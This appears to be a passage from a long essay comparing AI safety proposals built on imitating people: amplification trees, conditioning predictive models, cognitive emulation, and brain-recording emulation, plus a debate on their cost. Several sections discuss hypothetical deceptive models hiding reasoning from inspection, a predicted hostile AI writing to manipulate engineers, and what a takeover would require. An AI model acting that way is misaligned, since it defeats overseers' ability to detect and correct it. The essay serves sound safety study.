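Another version saves effort on reproducing typing errors by inferring a reward function from Bob's actions and imitating him with a somewhat noisy agent that pursues it. This can match how often Bob moves between different kinds of situation, even though Bob isn't really such an agent. Taylor was unsure how safe any of these versions was, because the imitator might be dangerous wherever it differed from the person. The risk seems greatest with the inferred reward, because in an unfamiliar situation the agent would do whatever scored well, as Krueger's unlimited planner would.

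### A tree of Bobs

Christiano's idea of training on a person and an AI working together can be applied repeatedly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls one form of this imitative amplification. Let M be a model and Amp(M) the combination of M and a person who answers a question and may ask M further questions. The engineers train M to imitate Amp(M). This improves M and therefore Amp(M), so they train M to imitate the improved combination and repeat the process.

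If training were perfect and went on forever, M would eventually answer questions as HCH does. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an enormous tree of people in which each person answers a question with help from others, who have help of their own.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* illustrates this kind of reasoning with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. With invented figures and one more layer of questions, the tree might look like this.

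| Call | Question | Asks for help from | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many pineapples are there in Denmark? | 2, 3 and 4 | About 230,000 |
| 2 | How many people live in Denmark? | Nobody | 6 million |
| 3 | How many pineapples does the average Dane eat in a year? | 5 and 6 | 1 |
| 4 | How long does a pineapple stay in storage? | Nobody | 2 weeks |
| 5 | What share of Danes eat pineapple? | Nobody | Half |
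| 6 | How many does a pineapple eater get through in a year? | Nobody | 2 |

In the first round, Bob works alone and answers simple questions such as calls 2, 4, 5 and 6, and the engineers train M₁ on his answers. In the second, he can answer call 3 by asking M₁ for the two numbers and multiplying them, and the engineers train M₂ on what he does. In the third, he answers call 1 with the help of M₂, dividing two weeks by a year and multiplying by six million pineapples. M₃ learns to give that answer without going through the tree.

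This deals with unfamiliar situations mainly by avoiding them. Suppose each call takes Bob fifteen minutes. If every question leads to three more, through ten layers below the first, the tree contains 88,573 calls, or about eleven years of work at 2,000 hours a year. But in each call the model only has to imitate fifteen minutes of Bob's work, and the data include many examples of that. It never has to imitate Bob after eleven years of work. The model also doesn't need to be told that it is copy 7, because a question about Danish pineapples is the same for every copy.

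It also matters that Bob works with the model while giving his demonstrations. If M₁ outputs an implausible statistic, he will probably question it and ask again, and his reaction becomes part of the training data. As in DAgger, the examples therefore cover the mistakes that the system makes. Dai worried about an imitation having to manage other imitations, since no one in Cohen's household had done that. Here Bob has done it in his demonstrations, knowing that he was working with models. Hubinger notes that the engineers could use M in place of Bob for some training calls, perhaps more often when M is confident, which would save Bob's time for the uncertain ones.

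The method still requires giving Bob the right questions. In later rounds, M receives questions written by other copies of M, and these may drift towards a style no person would use, so the engineers would have to keep sending samples to Bob. HCH uses a fixed tree, but Cohen preferred a management hierarchy that the imitations could rearrange.

### What gets lost between the pieces

Dividing work this way helps only if a person can break a hard question into easier ones. Hubinger warns that trees of people may not reproduce flashes of insight, and that the method won't produce a competitive system if difficult work depends on them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* makes a similar point about analogies. A person may solve a problem because it resembles one in a different field, but someone who sees only one piece of the work may not have the other problem in front of them.

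Some of the losses from splitting work into short calls are easy to count. Suppose a book has 20 chapters, and each call has time to compare two of them. The tree needs 190 comparisons to find every contradiction between two chapters. Finding contradictions that appear only when three chapters are read together would mean checking 1,140 sets of three, each too long for one call. An author who has read the whole book might notice that something is wrong. Bob also can't spend the weeks he would need to understand eigenvectors in a short call, so the tree can't easily do work that depends on a new subject unless somebody finds a way to explain it in pieces.

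The same division of work can hide a plan's harm from the people working on it. A Bob who would refuse to help with a dangerous plan might willingly work out the price of a pump for it, and the Bob who puts the answers together sees only a summary. Hubinger accepts that the people in the tree might carry out a bad policy by accident or on purpose, but he hopes that choosing and controlling them carefully would keep the tree safe.

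He doesn't trust training to produce an honest imitator of the tree, because a learned planner might arise inside M. In his first version, Amp(M) inspects M for deception whenever the engineers change the target that M imitates. In his second, the inspection is part of training, and M is trained both to imitate Amp(M) and to lower Amp(M)'s estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The inspector is at least as capable as the model that M was trained to copy, since it includes that model and a person. M could still become more capable than its target by finding a more compact way to compute the same answers, and a deceptive model might hide its reasoning if the inspection came too late.

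Hubinger suggests that it may be easier to check for myopia, meaning that M chooses answers by how close they are to HCH's rather than by their effects on the world. But the result about HCH assumes unlimited data, model capacity and training time. A real M trained on a finite set of questions has to extrapolate to questions outside that set.

### Asking for work from an imagined world

Amplification builds difficult work from easy pieces. *Conditioning Predictive Models* instead proposes giving a text-predicting model a description of circumstances in which capable people would have produced the work, and having the model predict what they wrote. To get good AI safety research, engineers might give the model the title page of an excellent paper from a trusted institute and let it continue the text.

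The model is trained with ordinary pretraining. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats the collection of training data as a camera pointed at the world. To predict what the camera will record next, the model has to infer what is happening outside the picture. Engineers can show the model an observation but can't tell it facts directly, so it has to work out which states of the world would best explain that observation.

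A small, informal test with GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, shows that describing a document's author can change what the model writes. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. When the title also said that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research group, it wrote an introduction that claimed to present a full solution and began to outline one. The model had already had some training as an assistant, and writing a confident introduction is much easier than solving the problem.

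Engineers want work that people rarely produce, so they have to describe something unlikely, and the model may infer an explanation they didn't intend. The paper gives the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, for which the best explanation would have been two brilliant players in 1990 but almost certainly a computer in 2022.

The same reasoning could lead a model to predict what a hostile AI would write. Suppose the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to the possibility that a deceptive AI already exists and would write whatever the engineers ask for, in order to manipulate them. If they ask for a paper that people have a 10% chance of writing this year, the model would put the probability that the AI wrote it at about 1%. If people have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing it, that probability rises to about 99%, and the model would mostly predict the AI's version. This could cause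 harm even if the model is not very intelligent, because a human-level guess at what a hostile superintelligence would write might mislead readers.

Conditioning therefore tends to work worst where engineers need it most. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers describing worlds in which powerful AI is less likely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or even one where some AI safety researchers go on working for a long time after a nuclear war. But each added condition is unlikely, and none can rule out the possibility that a hostile AI already exists and has faked the evidence. Training only on older text would lower the probability the model assigns to that possibility, but would discard a lot of data. Removing all AI-written text might train the model to predict only people, though any that slipped through would undermine this.

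This also conflicts with the tree of Bobs. If the engineers put one prediction back into the prompt and ask for the next stage, the prompt will contain a year's research that appeared overnight, and a powerful AI is a good explanation for that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore advises against most schemes that pass answers from one call to the next, and is pessimistic about amplification for predictive models. Running many separate predictions in parallel avoids this problem, but the total risk grows with each one. If each prediction has an independent 1% chance of imitating a hostile AI, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred does.

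Even a model that predicts only people may simulate them in strange situations. If engineers run a company by having a model predict interviews with Bill Gates, the simulated Gates might realise from the questions that his answers are running a company, and conclude that he is in a simulation. Nobody knows how he would react. Making the conditions less suspicious would help, as would asking only for work that people could plausibly have done. *Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts that this last restriction limits what the method can do, and that engineers would need another method for systems well beyond human ability.

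### Cognitive emulation

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI company Conjecture, would copy how people reach answers as well as the answers themselves. Despite the name, it doesn't involve scanning anybody's brain. It aims at "predictably boundable systems" whose abilities people can limit, and leaves full alignment for later. According to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, such a system would reason in ways people can follow, and would be good at chess for the same reasons that people are.

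If that worked, the engineers could see whether the system relied on controls or signatures when it assessed the strange plan with 999 signatures, and they could keep it away from jobs where they didn't know how it would reason. But the 2023 announcement didn't explain how to train or build such a system. Conjecture said it was holding back technical details because most other developers were racing to build AIs as powerful and general as possible.

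Readers disagreed about whether this was worth pursuing. One thought the plan was so disconnected from other safety research that it would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another replied that a really different approach was welcome because researchers in the field mostly didn't know what would work. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* argued that outsiders would have to take the system's safety on trust, and that others might copy a successful design without its safety properties.

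The plan later became more like ordinary software engineering. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* describes building AI from components, using language models sparingly and for specific, predictable tasks, and automating real workflows with "AI macros". Longterm Wiki's list of Conjecture's publications includes a December 2024 roadmap for what the company by then called "Cognitive Software". Small components with narrow tasks should be easier to test, and each is less likely to face a wholly new situation. But this approach is far from copying how a person thinks. Software made of predictable parts can be useful and fairly safe without resembling Bob, and if it doesn't resemble him, his good character is no reason to trust it.

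### Brain recordings that get older and older

Wyeth's plan in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* stays closer to copying a person. He argues that an emulation would care about its original, and he thinks it very difficult in practice to build a smarter agent that serves someone's values without building it around an emulation of them. Since nobody can scan a brain well enough, he wants a program to learn the emulation gradually from the person's behaviour and from recordings of their brain and body.

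The recordings are meant to address Yudkowsky's point that predicting a person is harder than being one. If the recordings show what Bob is thinking, his next action is much less uncertain. Wyeth observes that for a completely deterministic agent, predicting the next action is no harder than producing it. A plain simulation of Bob would then predict as well as any cleverer process, so training would be less likely to produce a cleverer one.

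Very recent recordings make the task too easy, because the model could learn to detect an action that Bob has already chosen. Wyeth would therefore supply older and older recordings as training goes on. With recordings a tenth of a second old, the model might detect the command on its way to Bob's fingers. With recordings ten seconds old, it would have to predict his next thoughts, and with recordings an hour old it would need something like Bob's F to carry his state forward.

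He would start from an untrained network. A large language model has learned a lot from other people's writing, so an agent built on one might be far more capable than Bob if the precautions failed. A network that had learned only from Bob would probably not start out much smarter than he is.

Wyeth later added that the biggest obstacle is the outside world. If a colleague walks into Bob's office and the model has only old recordings, it must predict the colleague as well as Bob, although it is supposed to imitate only Bob. To avoid this, the engineers would need a controlled environment in which the model receives everything that reaches Bob. That would make the learning problem cleaner, but the resulting record would probably cover fewer kinds of situation than five years of letters.

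The recordings also keep getting older while the imitator runs. If training ended with recordings a day old, an imitator running at a thousand times human speed would pass that age in about 86 seconds. After that, it would have to keep Bob's state up to date by itself for longer than any training example required. Wyeth says that running the emulation safely for a long time requires a good theory of how systems generalise while they keep learning, and he has only a preliminary sketch of one.

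Dai doubted that this was achievable. He said machine learning researchers had long struggled with out-of-distribution behaviour, so the problem was probably not neglected, and he hadn't heard of much practical or theoretical progress. Wyeth replied that generalisation was improving quickly in practice and that mathematicians were beginning to understand it. If the problem did prove intractable, he thought engineers could make it equally intractable for the system's abilities and its values, though this might reduce performance.

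That last point is the most interesting part of his reply, because an imitator that became confused about everything in a new situation would be useless but probably not very dangerous. The harmful case is an imitator that keeps Bob's skill at planning but loses his restraint. Training on brain recordings might preserve both if they depend on the same processes in Bob's brain and the model has learned those processes, but nobody has shown this.

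### Whether a careful team could afford it

Proposals like these help only if somebody can carry them out before a rival builds a more dangerous system. Hubinger expected language imitation to be competitive for general decision-making and similar thinking, but not for fine motor control. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* warns that demonstrations have to come from experts, while non-experts can often judge results. Wyeth thinks imitators would fall further behind as developers put more computing power into rival systems. He would like a pause on the more dangerous kinds of AI so that emulated researchers could catch up.

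Dai and Cohen argued at length in 2019 about how much it would take to train an imitation. Dai pointed out that far fewer possible systems imitate a person accurately enough to be safe than match a person's capability. A developer who wants only capability can use a crude, inefficient training method to find a smarter learner, which can then work out what it needs to know about people from little data. Training an imitation requires using the crude method directly on people, which takes a great deal of data about them.

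Cohen saw no such difference. If training can produce a smart general agent, he replied, it can also produce a smart predictor, and either can start with plenty of knowledge about the world. A predictor that imitates a household has to model the household's understanding of the world, and an agent acting in the world has to model people. He thought the two tasks were about equally hard. The agent also has to search for plans, which can take a lot of computing, and predict how people would react to many actions it never takes. An imitator only has to predict what the people it imitates do in the situations it encounters.

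Dai answered that the agent can choose what to model. It can ignore Bob's moods and memories if they don't affect its plan, while an imitator has to reproduce them because training scores it on everything Bob does. He thought this explained why reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitation did. Cohen attributed the results in games to the agents' special advantage of being able to assume that the other players are much like themselves. He also thought that an imitator with limited capacity would drop the quirks first, because Bob's task influences most of his actions more than his quirks do.

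They agreed that for some jobs an agent needs to know less about people than an imitator does. Chess requires no knowledge of people, and Cohen accepted that driving requires only a coarse model of them. They disagreed about whether the same is true of taking over the world. Cohen thought a takeover would require a good model of how people reason about strategy and when they become suspicious. He guessed that the experience needed to predict people was much greater than the further experience needed to take control.

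If h is 100 units and d is 5, the imitator is ready at 100 and the dangerous agent at 105. A careful team then needs no resource advantage, but it has very little time to use its imitators before somebody else catches up. If Dai is right that a dangerous agent needs only a rough model of people, and that model takes 25 units, the agent is ready at 30. A careful team would then need more than three times its rivals' resources to have its imitator ready at the same time.

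Dai had two reasons to expect the second case. Killing everyone might not require a detailed understanding of human strategy. A safe imitator also has to get Bob's values right, while a hostile agent needs to know little more than that people have different values from its own and will probably resist. Cohen thought moderate errors in an imitation's values would be tolerable, for the reasons he gave when Dai asked about panic and ambition. If so, the imitation can be less accurate and needs fewer resources, but his argument that it is practical then depends on his argument that it is safe.

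Later experience with language models partly supports each of them. Developers got broad abilities by training on human text, which suggests that prediction is an affordable way to build a capable system. They then added reinforcement learning to make the systems more useful, and Binz and colleagues found that this stage made models slightly worse at predicting people. Customers pay for competence, so a developer who insisted on an accurate imitation of Bob would have to bear the extra cost. That would include the cost of collecting examples of the rare moments when Bob's restraint matters, which do little to improve an average score.
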